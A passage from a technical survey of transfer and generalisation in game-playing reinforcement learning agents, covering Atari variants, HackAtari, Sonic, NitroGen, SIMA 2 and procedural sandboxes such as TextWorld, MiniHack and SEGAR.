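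None of the three Atari experiments measured how much its games shared. Rusu and colleagues (2022) describe work of this kind as relying on "suspected but unqualified overlaps between tasks". In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) raised the same difficulty to explain why they were building a new benchmark from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. They observed that transfer on Atari usually produces fairly small gains, and that large gains may be impossible because the games are so different. If so, a better transfer method might not raise the scores.

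A network can rely heavily on what it learned from earlier games and perform worse as a result. *Progressive Neural Networks* measured how strongly each new column's decisions depended on the frozen columns. Transfer was worst when the network relied completely on old visual features and learned none of its own, and best when it combined old features with new ones. The paper suggests that the old features might be just good enough to produce a mediocre policy, after which the agent stops finding better policies.

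As a positive control, Rusu and colleagues ran the same method on copies of *Pong* that they had recoloured, flipped, enlarged or covered in noise, so they could be confident that the games had something in common. With one source game, the average transfer score was 209%, against 132% on the separate Atari titles. The method can therefore transfer skills, which suggests that the separate titles have less in common for it to use. The comparison does not show how close 132% is to the best possible result. Measuring that would require knowing what the two games share, which is easier with versions of one title and easier still in a sandbox.

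A positive result is less ambiguous because it shows that the games shared something, though not what they shared. Networks trained on much larger collections do transfer to new games, so this is the strongest reason to doubt that separate games have little in common.

### Policies trained on many commercial games

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Recordings of games rarely include the buttons the player pressed, so the team collected videos in which an on-screen picture of a gamepad lights up as the player uses it. A second network read the buttons and joysticks from this picture, and it got the buttons right 96% of the time. NitroGen then learned to imitate the players. It takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions, in the same gamepad format for every game.

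Without further training, NitroGen made some progress on most of 30 tasks in ten games, including fights, navigation and platform jumping. These results are not evidence of how it would perform in unseen games. Some of the ten games have fixed layouts that may have appeared in its training videos, although NitroGen did about as well in games that generate a new layout each time.

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues removed one game from the training data, trained a network on the rest, then trained it further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on the missing game, with the same data and computing power. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike (a dungeon game whose levels change on every attempt). Across the different amounts of data they tried from the missing game, pretraining raised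 the task completion rate by an average of 10% in relative terms. With only 30 hours of data, the gain reached 52% on the type of task that benefited most.

That is real transfer between separate commercial games, but the average is modest for so much pretraining. Action role-playing games made up 35% of the training hours, so one of the two test games was a new title in a familiar genre. The network also always trained on the new game before the test, so this was not zero-shot play.

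*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) came closer to a zero-shot test. Its agent, a version of the language model Gemini that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, learned from human play and then from reinforcement learning in seven commercial games and three research environments. The team held out two games completely: *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village, and *Minecraft*, from which they took 50 tasks involving combat, mining and crafting. For comparison, they recruited people who had played video games but neither of these, and gave them written instructions on the rules and controls.

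The team reports that the agent could carry out non-trivial tasks in environments it had not trained on, which earlier agents trained from scratch largely failed to do. Similarities between the held-out games and the training games explain much of this. ASKA looks different and has its own rules, but like several of the training games it involves gathering resources, using menus, crafting tools, building and fighting.

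*Minecraft* raises a separate problem because Gemini's original training included a great deal of material about the game, so the agent had knowledge of it despite never having played it. The team saw this as a chance to test whether the model could act on that knowledge. They chose ASKA partly because it was released only in 2024, which makes it a better test of play in an unfamiliar game. Anyone who tests a pretrained model on a held-out game now has to consider its pretraining data as well as the games it has played.

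Training on many small games can also help. Luo and colleagues describe Game2Player, a 2026 system that adapted web games into 568 training environments and collected 307 hours of play in them. Training on this material raised a model's average progress on a separate benchmark, GameWorld, from 30.0% to 53.1%. A gain of that size suggests that separate games have something in common.

The same survey reports a controlled experiment that helps to explain what games have in common. Researchers trained 120 configurations of a game-playing model, varying its size, the amount of data and the number of game worlds the data came from. More data improved performance in the training worlds, while more varied data improved it in related worlds but did little for distant ones. Early in training, the model improved in almost all worlds at once, apparently because it was learning to use the interface.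 Later gains were confined to the training worlds and similar ones.

If this pattern is general, it may help explain why transfer on Atari was so weak. Commercial games for the same controller tend to share conventions, such as using one stick to move and the other to look around. Atari's designers all had the same joystick, but its function changed from one game to the next.

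## Testing on variants of one game

Separately designed games may have too little in common for transfer between them to show up in a score. Researchers can reduce that risk by training an agent on some levels or variants of one game or series and testing it on others, which share objects, controls and most of their rules. The original designers made the variations in the Sonic games and in the alternative modes of Atari cartridges, which gives some protection against experimenter's bias. In a newer approach, researchers make their own changes to Atari games, which adds variety but weakens that protection.

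### Sonic: familiar objects in new layouts

Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three Sonic platform games, in which the player runs and jumps through each level, mostly from left to right. The games group levels into zones. Levels in the same zone look alike and contain the same objects but have different layouts. The researchers picked 11 zones at random and held out one level from each for testing, which left 47 levels for training. For example, the second level of Green Hill Zone is a test level, while the first and third are training levels. In a test level, an agent therefore meets mostly familiar objects in a new layout.

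Researchers may train on the 47 levels for as long as they like. The agent then plays each test level for one million steps, or about 18 hours of game time, and keeps learning as it plays. Nothing it learns on one test level may carry over to the next. A version of sticky actions keeps it from relying on exact memorised action sequences.

An agent earns up to 9,000 points in proportion to how far it gets through a level, and a speed bonus adds up to 1,000. The score is the average over all episodes in the million steps, so it includes the agent's first attempts as well as its best ones. Nichol and colleagues limited practice to a million steps because an agent with unlimited time might learn every level from scratch, without transfer. The benchmark therefore measures how much prior training speeds up learning, an easier task than zero-shot play.

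They tested two algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, each with and without pretraining on the 47 levels:

| Algorithm | From scratch | After pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,488.8 | 3,127.9 | 110% |
| Rainbow | 2,748.6 | 2,969.2 | 8% |

Skills appeared to transfer well between Sonic levels with PPO but barely with Rainbow, so testing only one of the two algorithms would have been misleading.

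Much of the difference comes from the baseline scores. Rainbow stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO soon discards each batch and so learns less from a million steps. PPO from scratch even did worse than JERK, a short script that uses no screen input and scored 1,904. JERK runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly replays the button sequences that have earned the most. The 110% gain is less impressive than it looks because the baseline is so weak. The best pretrained score is only 14% above the best score from scratch, and Nichol and colleagues described the two as not much different.

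Pretraining also worked less well for Rainbow. After pretraining, Rainbow averaged about 3,150 on its training levels and PPO about 5,080, so Rainbow had probably learned less that could transfer. Any benefit had disappeared by the end of the test, when Rainbow scored 3,704 with pretraining and 3,706 without it. PPO scored 3,926 with pretraining and 1,755 without it.

Four people also took the test, practising for two hours on the training levels and then playing each test level for an hour. They averaged 7,438.2, more than twice the best agent's score. People can guess that a spring will launch them or that a button opens a door, whereas the agents had to discover this. Agents also struggled where progress required going backwards. In one underwater level, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds on a detour before moving further right.

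More pretraining would not have closed the gap, because after about 50 million steps PPO kept improving on the training levels but not on the test levels. Its zero-shot score hardly rose after the first few million steps.

### Modes and difficulty switches on Atari cartridges

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of the same game, which players chose with switches on the console. Some versions change how fast things move, some hide objects, and some change the penalty for a mistake. The Arcade Learning Environment uses these switches to offer 414 variants of 48 games.

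In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other versions with no further training. The table compares its scores on five variants with those of a DQN trained on the variant itself, also for 50 million frames, and those of an agent that always chooses the single best joystick action.

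| Variant | Trained on the default game | Trained on the variant | One fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| *Hero*, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| *Breakout*, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 259 | 754 | 193 |

The agent scored 31.4 on the default *Freeway* game but only half that on the first variant, which uses the same pictures. In heavier traffic, it would have scored higher by holding the joystick up and ignoring the cars. When the researchers tested the policy at intervals during training, its score in heavier traffic first rose and then fell, while its score on the default game kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a learner becomes increasingly specialised to its training examples.

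*Hero*, in which the player searches a maze for a trapped miner, is a more ambiguous case. An agent trained on the default version could reach level 3 or 4, but it failed when it started at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suspected that it had memorised routes, because level 5 introduces very few new rules. But its mazes are also harder, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

They then combined two standard remedies for overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises large weights. With both, the zero-shot score in heavier *Freeway* traffic rose from 0.2 to 5.8, but the score with invisible bricks in *Breakout* fell from 43.4 to 31.0. The researchers had chosen the strength of both remedies using *Freeway*, so the *Freeway* results may overstate the benefit.

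The remedies helped more when the agent trained for another 50 million frames on the variant. In *Hero* from level 5, a network pretrained with them reached 4,105, while one pretrained without them reached 497. A network trained from scratch for 50 million frames reached 1,425, so ordinary fine-tuning was harmful even within one game.

The benefit of pretraining depends on how many variants the agent has to learn. For the *Hero* variant, a network trained on the default game and then on the variant scored 4,105 after 100 million frames in total, while a network trained from scratch on the variant for 100 million frames scored 5,027. But the 50 million frames of pretraining are needed only once, so learning n variants takes 50 + 50n million frames with pretraining and 100n million from scratch.

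### What happens when changes combine

Farebrother and colleagues had chosen a few variants from each game. Rusu and colleagues used every variant of three games, 72 in all, and asked which changes caused the trouble. The old game manuals made this possible, because the designers had built the variants by combining a few separate changes:

| Game | Changes that the designers combined | Variants |
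|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | Wider player's cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs, invisible aliens (each on or off) | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
| *Breakout* | Narrower paddle (on or off), three sets of scoring rules, four ways of aiming the ball or hiding the wall | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 |
| *Freeway* | Harsher penalty for collisions (on or off), constant or random vehicle speeds, four densities of traffic | 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 |

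The researchers trained an expert on each variant from scratch for 200 million steps, using an improved version of Rainbow. They then tested the default game's expert on every other variant, both without further training and after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. They expressed each result as a percentage of the score of the expert trained on that variant.

They analysed the scores using analysis of variance, a statistical method that tests whether differences between groups are larger than the scatter within them. Consider two changes in *Space Invaders*. Let S be 1 if the shields move and 0 if they don't, and let B be 1 if the bombs fall faster and 0 if they don't. The average score can then be written as

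score = m + aS + bB + cSB

Suppose the agent scores 1,000 on the default game, 800 with moving shields and 600 with fast bombs. Then m = 1,000, a = −200 and b = −400. If the effects added up, the agent would score 400 with both changes. If it scores 100 instead, c = −300, and this extra loss is called an interaction. The method compares the variation that an effect such as c produces with the variation among agents on the same variant. Their ratio, F, should be near 1 if the effect is absent.

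Five on-off changes give 32 versions of a game, each with its own average score. If the changes did not interact, six numbers would describe all 32 scores, one for the default game and one for each change. The remaining 26 numbers describe the interactions. For zero-shot scores, the ratio for all interactions together was about 118 in *Space Invaders*, 31 in *Breakout* and 100 in *Freeway*. Rusu and colleagues concluded that interactions explain much of the variation in zero-shot performance. Testing an agent on each change separately therefore does not show how it will cope with several at once.

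This result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers analysed raw scores, which show an interaction even when each change cuts the score by the same proportion regardless of the other. For example, if an agent starts at 1,000 points, moving shields leave 80% of the score and fast bombs leave 60%, then both together leave 48%, or 480 points, but adding the two losses predicts 400. Second, they kept only the three best agents from each search over settings. These agents probably differ less from one another than ordinary runs do, which raises F.

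An agent can do worse on a variant it hasn't trained on even when that variant is no harder to learn than the original game. The difficulty switch in *Freeway*, which decides whether a collision knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb, is an example. Agents trained from scratch scored about the same with the switch on or off, but the switch significantly affected the zero-shot score of the agent trained on the default game.

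The percentages also need careful interpretation because they depend on how good each expert is. In the timed version of *Breakout*, the ball and bricks behave as usual, but the screen shows the time instead of the score. The expert on the default game scored more than 100% on this version, mostly because the agents trained on it for just as long had learned poorly.

Fine-tuning beat both the unchanged policy and 10 million steps of training from scratch on a majority of variants, though by very different amounts. The default game was often not the best starting point. Rusu and colleagues tested every expert on every variant of its game and found the three that transferred best to each. Picking one of these three at random for each episode gave a median of over 40% of the local expert's score in all three games, better than always using the default expert. But finding the best three requires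 trying every expert on the new variant, which uses up some of the playing time that transfer is supposed to save.

Another option is to train one agent on many variants from the start. In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Taiga and colleagues (2023) pretrained an IMPALA agent on several modes and difficulties of a game, then fine-tuned it on unseen ones. For the same total amount of pretraining data, agents trained on more variants generalised better. As the number of variants grew, a larger network became critical to good performance. Part of the weakness found in earlier experiments may therefore come from training on a single version, where an agent cannot tell which features of the game are permanent.

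### Editing a game while it runs

Because the source code of the Atari games is not public, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory during play. In *Freeway*, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and writing zero into all of them turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' speeds, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

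Some edits take more work. In *Pong*, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites the first on every step, so only changes to the second have any effect. The researchers used the second cell to build a version in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The software does this by repeatedly resetting the paddle to its last position while the ball is moving towards the agent.

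In *Pong*, the opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball. An agent could learn to win by watching that paddle instead of the ball. Maps of the screen areas that most influence the agent's choices can't show whether it does this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Freezing the opponent tests for it by breaking the link between paddle and ball without making the ball any harder to hit.

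Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the ordinary games for 10 million frames and tested them on altered versions. They also trained PPO agents directly on the altered games and had at least three people play both versions of each game. The table gives six of their nine comparisons.

| Change | PPO, ordinary game | Same PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, ordinary game | People, altered game |
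|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| *Freeway*: cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Boxing*: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| *Donkey Kong*: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

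The *Pong* result supports the suspicion. PPO learned the altered game well when trained on it, so the network could track the ball. Training on the ordinary game did not require this, because following the paddle worked just as well. The new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze produced a similar pattern, which suggests the agent had learned a route through one maze rather than how to navigate.

People were poor at ordinary *Pong*, and on the altered version PPO did about as well as they did. PPO and people differ in how their scores changed between the two versions. The random floor, the return of an agent that acts uniformly at random under the same test conditions, is −20.1 in the altered version. If the floor in ordinary *Pong* is about the same, PPO fell from 36.1 points above it to 7.5, a drop of 79%. People rose from 6.4 to 7.9, a gain of 23%, though with so few players the gain is well within the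 scatter.

### Do agents fail at easier games?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) concentrated on simplifications, which they define as changes that leave people's scores the same or better. Poor results on harder variants would be unsurprising, since people find those harder too. But if people cope with a change and agents do not, they argue, the agents must have learned the wrong thing. By then HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One stops all the cars in *Freeway*, and another moves the shields in *Space Invaders* by one to three pixels, which many players would not notice.

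The researchers tested agents trained with several algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. To measure a drop in performance, the researchers subtracted the random floor separately from the original and altered scores, since a change to a game can also change how well random play does:

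change = (altered score − altered floor) / (original score − original floor) − 1

A value of −0.5 means that the agent lost half of its advantage over random play.

Every type of agent lost significant performance overall. SCoBots, which work from a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, lost the least, at 20%, but someone has to adapt such agents to each domain. IMPALA, which had a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, also lost performance but stayed above the human reference on average. Blüml and colleagues concluded that the design of the network or the whole agent matters more for adaptation than the choice of learning algorithm.

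The human study involved well over a hundred people recruited online, none chosen for being professional players. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary game for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People largely maintained their scores under changes that greatly lowered the agents' scores.

The comparison is not quite even, because people always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour with the game, and kept learning throughout, while the agents could not learn during the test. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from extra practice rather than zero-shot generalisation. The researchers also picked the 15 variations from those on which most agents had done badly, so the study can show that agents fail where people succeed, but not how often this happens.

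The 2024 results for *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong* suggest that a game that is easier for a person may not be easier for a learning agent. With the dangers removed, people walked safely to the end of the level, where the large rewards are. PPO scored zero even when it trained on the altered versions for 10 million frames. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agent had never received a reward for finishing a level. People understood from the start that the kangaroo should reach her child, but the agent could learn this only from the score.

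A zero in *Kangaroo* is therefore weak evidence that the original agent relied on a shortcut, because the agent may never have learned to pursue the game's goal. The evidence is stronger in *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where PPO trained on the altered version did well. Studies that claim an agent learned the wrong thing should also train an agent on the altered version as a control. "Intelligence" in the 2025 paper's title means only the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

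### Related tasks from outsiders, in short supply

When tasks are variants of one game, a researcher knows they are related and often knows which parts changed, so a failure to transfer is easier to interpret than one between separate games. In Sonic and the Atari modes, the variations were made by commercial designers who had no reason to favour any learning method.

HackAtari uses existing Atari games but replaces their original variations with ones designed by researchers. Some of these were meant to expose a weakness the researchers already suspected. Such variations test a specific hypothesis well, but the average drop in performance across the set depends on which changes the researchers thought of.

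All of these designs are short of tasks. Nichol and colleagues had only the levels made by the Sonic designers, and with 11 test levels a single one can sway the result. Green Hill Zone alone accounted for more than a third of PPO's average gain from pretraining, and without it the gain falls from 110% to about 84%. Atari games have fewer than nine variants each on average, so holding some out leaves very few to train on. Farebrother and colleagues got no positive results from methods designed to learn from many related tasks, and noted that other benchmarks usually offer many more variations.

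Researchers also cannot set the difficulty freely. The modes of *Hero* start the player at level 1, level 5 and so on in steps of five, and the designers decided how much harder each level is. HackAtari lets researchers make finer adjustments to whatever they can find in memory, such as the speed of a car, but adding an eleventh lane to *Freeway* would require changing the program. A researcher who wants to know how much traffic makes a policy fail can test only the four densities that the cartridge provides.

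## How a sandbox makes many games from one set of rules

The designer of a sandbox has the rules and a program that assembles games from them, so adding a lane or a room can be as simple as changing a number. Researchers can't add an eleventh lane to *Freeway* because they have only the finished game. TextWorld is a good example of a sandbox because the rules of a small TextWorld game fit in a short table.

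### Facts that commands use up

The kitchen game that Côté and colleagues used as an example starts with five facts: the player, the fridge and the table are each in the kitchen, the apple is in the fridge, and the fridge is closed. A command works only if certain facts are true, and it replaces one fact with another. Seven rules cover everything that can change in this kitchen:

| Rule | What else must be true | Fact it removes | Fact it adds |
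|---|---|---|---|
| Open a container | Player is in the same room | Container is closed | Container is open |
| Close a container | Player is in the same room | Container is open | Container is closed |
| Take food from a container | Same room, and container is open | Food is in the container | Player has the food |
| Take food from a surface | Player is in the same room | Food is on the surface | Player has the food |
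| Put food in a container | Same room, and container is open | Player has the food | Food is in the container |
| Put food on a surface | Player is in the same room | Player has the food | Food is on the surface |
| Eat food | Nothing | Player has the food | Food is eaten |

This is a form of linear logic. In ordinary logic, a true statement stays true no matter how often it is used, which makes it awkward to describe a fridge that was closed and is now open. In linear logic, a rule consumes the facts it uses unless it explicitly keeps them. Taking the apple removes the fact that it was in the fridge, so the apple can't be in two places.

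The same rules let the program work out every state the game can reach. It starts from the opening state, applies every rule that fits, and repeats this with each new state until no new ones appear. The kitchen has eight states, since the fridge is open or closed and the apple is in the fridge, on the table, in the player's hands or eaten. Adding a sandwich that the player can also move and eat would raise the number to 32. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

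### Building a game that can be won

The generator first builds a map with a random walk, a path that moves across a grid one random step at a time. The researcher sets the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether doors separate the rooms. On a small grid, the map is more compact and often contains more loops. The generator then spreads objects across the rooms and can put portable ones inside containers or on surfaces.

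The game also needs a goal. Côté and colleagues call a sequence of commands that wins a game a quest. Each command after the first must depend on a fact that the previous one added. "Open fridge, take apple" qualifies because the player can't take the apple while the fridge is closed. "Open fridge, close fridge" also meets this requirement, but the generator rejects sequences that return the world to an earlier state. The facts that the last command adds become the condition for winning.

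A generator can find a quest by chaining rules forwards from a starting state. If the player begins in a room north of the kitchen, it might produce "open door, go south, open fridge, take apple, eat apple". This works poorly when the researcher wants a particular ending, because the generator has to produce every possible quest and then search for one with that ending. If four commands were available at every turn, there would be about a trillion sequences of 20 commands to search.

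The alternative is to start from the goal and chain rules backwards. For the apple, this takes three steps:

1. The goal is that the apple is eaten. Only the "eat" rule adds this fact, and it needs the player to have the apple. The generator puts the player in the kitchen and gives them an apple.
2. The player could have got the apple from a container. The rule for this needs an open container in the same room with the apple inside. The kitchen doesn't have one, so the generator creates an open fridge and moves the apple into it.
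3. The fridge is open, and the "open" rule needs a closed one. The generator closes the fridge and stops, which makes this the starting state.

Reading the steps from last to first gives the winning commands: open fridge, take apple from fridge, eat apple. If step 2 had taken the apple from a surface, for example, the generator would have created a table instead of a fridge, and the game would have been shorter. Creating missing objects, which Côté and colleagues call "fact creation", lets the generator build the world around the quest instead of searching for a quest in a finished world.

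Every game built this way can be won from the start, because the generator has already found a sequence of commands that reaches the goal. The player can still make a game unwinnable, though. Côté and colleagues show a game in which the player must put a grape on a bench. A player who eats the grape can no longer win, because no rule brings back eaten food.

### Turning facts into text

The player reads sentences that a context-free grammar generates from the list of facts, and never sees the list itself. The grammar is a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or further placeholders. For example, the template "There is a [noun] here. It is [adjective]." might become "There is a box here. It is red." Two nouns and two adjectives can name four objects, such as a dusty box and a red cup. Some names contain hints, for instance that a red key opens a red chest.

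The same grammar generates the instructions, which can describe every command in the quest, describe only the last one, or be left out, so the player has to work out the goal. The researcher can also choose between two styles. The "house" style describes an ordinary home, with objects such as a "chilled sandwich". The "basic" style removes almost all variation and calls the same sandwich something like "adj6 snack6".

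Because the wording is separate from the rules, a researcher can change the words while keeping the map and quest, or change the map while keeping the words. This helps show whether a drop in score comes from language or navigation. Separately written text games don't allow this comparison, since each has its own vocabulary, map and puzzles.

### Using the true state

The program keeps the full list of facts while the agent plays, so it can provide information that a hand-written game normally would not. It can list the valid commands, which are those the game understands and that either change the state or return information about it. It can also keep track of a sequence of commands that wins from the current position, and update it when the player makes a mistake.

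The table shows a game in which the player puts the apple on the table instead of eating it. The second column counts only commands that change the state, not commands such as "look".

| Command | Choices at that point | Commands still needed to win | Intermediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fridge | 1 | 2 | Positive |
| Take apple from fridge | 2 | 1 | Positive |
| Put apple on table | 4 | 2 | Negative |
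| Take apple from table | 2 | 1 | Positive |
| Eat apple | 4 | 0 | Positive, and the game is won |

The optional intermediate reward is positive when the last command shortened the winning sequence, negative when it lengthened it, and zero otherwise. Closing the fridge after taking the apple would earn zero, because it makes no difference to the quest. Without the intermediate reward, the agent gets a reward only when it wins, and in a long quest it may never win by chance.

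Giving the agent the list of valid commands makes an even bigger difference. An agent that types its commands from a vocabulary of 100 words has 10,000 possible two-word commands on the first turn, and only "open fridge" changes anything. An agent that receives the list has a handful of options. Côté and colleagues point out that using the list turns the task into a different type of text game, in which the player chooses from a menu. Their random agent chose from the list while the other two agents typed their commands, so they warned readers not to compare the scores directly. Agents tested on identical TextWorld games can therefore face very different problems.

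### What the 2018 generator left out

Requiring each command to depend on the one before it makes quests easy to generate but keeps them simple. In a hand-written adventure, a player may have to find a rope in one place and a lamp in another before entering a cave. A single chain of commands can't represent two separate errands that are both needed for a later step. Côté and colleagues suggested replacing the chain with a graph of dependent actions.

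Nothing in a generated game happened unless the player did something, so a door could not lock itself after ten turns. There were no other characters or players, and commands always had the same effect in the same state. Côté and colleagues classified 35 of the 50 hand-written games they collected as involving time and 32 as involving combat. An agent could therefore master every generated game without meeting problems that are common in hand-written ones.

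### What later sandboxes share

Later sandboxes differ in which parts of a game they keep the same. *MiniHack the Planet*, by Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), builds its sandbox on NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game. *Meta Arcade*, by Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues (2021), assembles 24 arcade games from shared parts. *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)*, by Hjelm, Mazoure and colleagues (2022), creates a flat world of balls, magnets and patches of sand. *PlayTrain*, by Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to write the games. The table also includes Avalon, the three-dimensional survival game described earlier.

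| Sandbox | Who wrote the rules | What every game shares | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniHack | NetHack's developers | Monsters, items and how they interact | Layout, contents, rewards, available actions |
| Meta Arcade | The researchers | Six actions, a stock of game parts, scoring | Which parts appear, and their size, speed and colour |
| SEGAR | The researchers | Rules that apply to objects with given properties | Every starting value, appearance, rewards and the rules |
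| Avalon | The researchers | Actions, physics, reward | Terrain, food, animals, obstacles |
| PlayTrain | A language model, from a person's description | Eight actions, a 64-by-64-pixel picture, reward equal to the change in score | Anything the model can program |

SEGAR's rules are the most like TextWorld's, but a TextWorld rule applies to a type of object, such as a container, while a SEGAR rule applies to any object with the right properties. The friction rule, for example, needs one object with a mass, a velocity and an acceleration, and another with a friction value. A researcher who invents a new surface only has to give it a friction value, and the existing rule will slow whatever rolls over it. The rules need not be realistic. In SEGAR's example code, friction slows heavy objects less than light ones, although mass would make no difference on real level ground.

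MiniHack's levels share a much larger set of rules. A level can include any of more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, and NetHack's developers have already worked out how these affect one another. For example, a player can wear a towel as a blindfold against monsters with a dangerous gaze, wipe grease off their fingers with it, or wet it and use it as a weapon. Researchers who built an environment from scratch would have to program each of these uses.

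Avalon's tasks share a goal as well as rules. In most sandboxes the researcher writes a reward for each task, but in Avalon the agent always needs food, and Albrecht and colleagues change the world so that getting it takes a particular skill. The "climb" generator puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it, and the "jump" generator surrounds the food with a chasm. Placing one obstacle inside the other creates a task that needs both skills, without a new reward or rule.

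Meta Arcade's games share a scoring scheme, but the same score can mean different things in different games. Every game has a maximum score of 100, which keeps the values an agent learns in a similar range from game to game. In games that can be lost, losing subtracts 100 points. An agent that clears 19 of the 20 blocks in the suite's version of *Breakout* and then misses the ball scores −5 (19 × 5 − 100), which is worse than the zero it could get by doing nothing in some other games. Staley and colleagues acknowledge that an average of zero can indicate successful learning in some games and avoiding play in others.

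Sharing parts does not guarantee transfer between games. Staley and colleagues trained one PPO agent on three games with paddles (*Breakout*, *Duel* and *Pong*), then gave it a million steps on each of four others. It learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch in the two that also had a bouncing ball, but benefited little in the other two, which were shooting games and very quick to learn anyway. An agent trained on a more varied trio, which involved collecting blocks, crossing a maze and shooting, gained nothing in three of four new games. The exception was *Tunneler*, which it learned after three million steps, although PPO had failed to learn it from scratch in ten million. Staley and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and they had given the games a common colour scheme to make transfer easier.

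PlayTrain's games have the least in common. Its 24 main games are copies of eight Atari and 16 Procgen games. They share one set of controls but have separate rules, so together they are a collection benchmark. A researcher can still use PlayTrain as a sandbox by asking the model for many versions of one game. How much those versions have in common depends on the request.

### How one game becomes many

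MiniHack levels come from short files in a language that NetHack's developers created for describing levels. One file of fewer than a dozen lines picks lava, water or ice at random, draws two rivers of it, adds two random monsters and a staircase, and turns 5% of the floor into trees. Every run produces a different level. Researchers can also build levels in Python. In one such task, the agent must find a wand in a labyrinth, use it to kill a Minotaur and then eat the apple it was guarding.

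A sandbox lets researchers complicate a familiar task a little at a time. Samvelyan and colleagues rebuilt a task in which the agent crosses a row of rooms, taken from MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid worlds. With two rooms, adding monsters, locked doors or lava walls slowed learning, and with all three the agents made no progress. With four rooms, they learned only the plain version and the one with monsters. Researchers can see which addition an agent can't handle, which is hard to do with two unrelated games.

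In Meta Arcade, each game is a file listing its parts and their attributes, and a researcher can replace almost any number in the file with a range. One *Breakout* file can therefore produce a different paddle, ball and wall in every episode. Staley and colleagues admit that it is unclear when a changed game becomes a new one. For example, their *Invasion* game has falling blocks that the player must avoid, but an easier version they used for training had blocks to collect, which is also the idea behind *Avalanche*, another game in the suite.

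SEGAR offers a way to put a number on such differences. Each task has a list of starting values, such as the positions and masses of its objects, so the program can measure how far apart two sets of tasks are. Hjelm and colleagues used the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets of n tasks, x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₙ, it is

W₂ = min √( (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ, yⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² )

where d is the ordinary distance between two lists of values, j(i) is the test task paired with training task i, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Suppose that only the ball's starting position varies, that two training tasks put it at 0.1 and 0.3, and that two test tasks put it at 0.2 and 0.6. The cheapest pairing moves 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.6, so the distance is √((0.01 + 0.09)/2), or about 0.22.

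Hjelm and colleagues trained PPO agents on various sets of tasks and tested them on others. Scores dropped more between training and testing when the two sets were further apart (p = 0.000015). The relationship was clearest in arenas containing only the agent and its goal. It was weak at best in arenas with magnets or patches of sand, and it disappeared in the easiest tasks. The distance measure covers only starting conditions, so it would be zero between two tasks that differ only in their rules or rewards. It is a better measure of similarity than a researcher's impression, but it does not yet show whether transfer between two sets of rules is possible.

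PlayTrain can change more than any of the other systems, with less effort. The user describes a game in a short text, and the language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes it as a single file that runs in a web browser. One more request is usually enough to produce a variant. Truong and colleagues changed the theme of *Frostbite* from the Arctic to a jungle without changing its rules, and replaced the pyramid in *Q\*bert* with a much larger flat map. Their variant of *Breakout* has three balls and smaller bricks, and a lost ball doesn't come back. Agents can train on this variant as a new game, but it is a poor diagnostic test. If an agent trained on the ordinary version failed at it, the researcher would have to request versions that make the changes one at a time to find out which change was responsible.

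### Checking what the generator produces

None of these later systems builds a game backwards from its goal as TextWorld does, so checking whether a game works takes more effort. For Avalon's test set of 1,000 worlds, Albrecht and colleagues replaced those that players reported as practically impossible. Just one of the worlds turned out to have actually been impossible, and they found it only because people had played every level.

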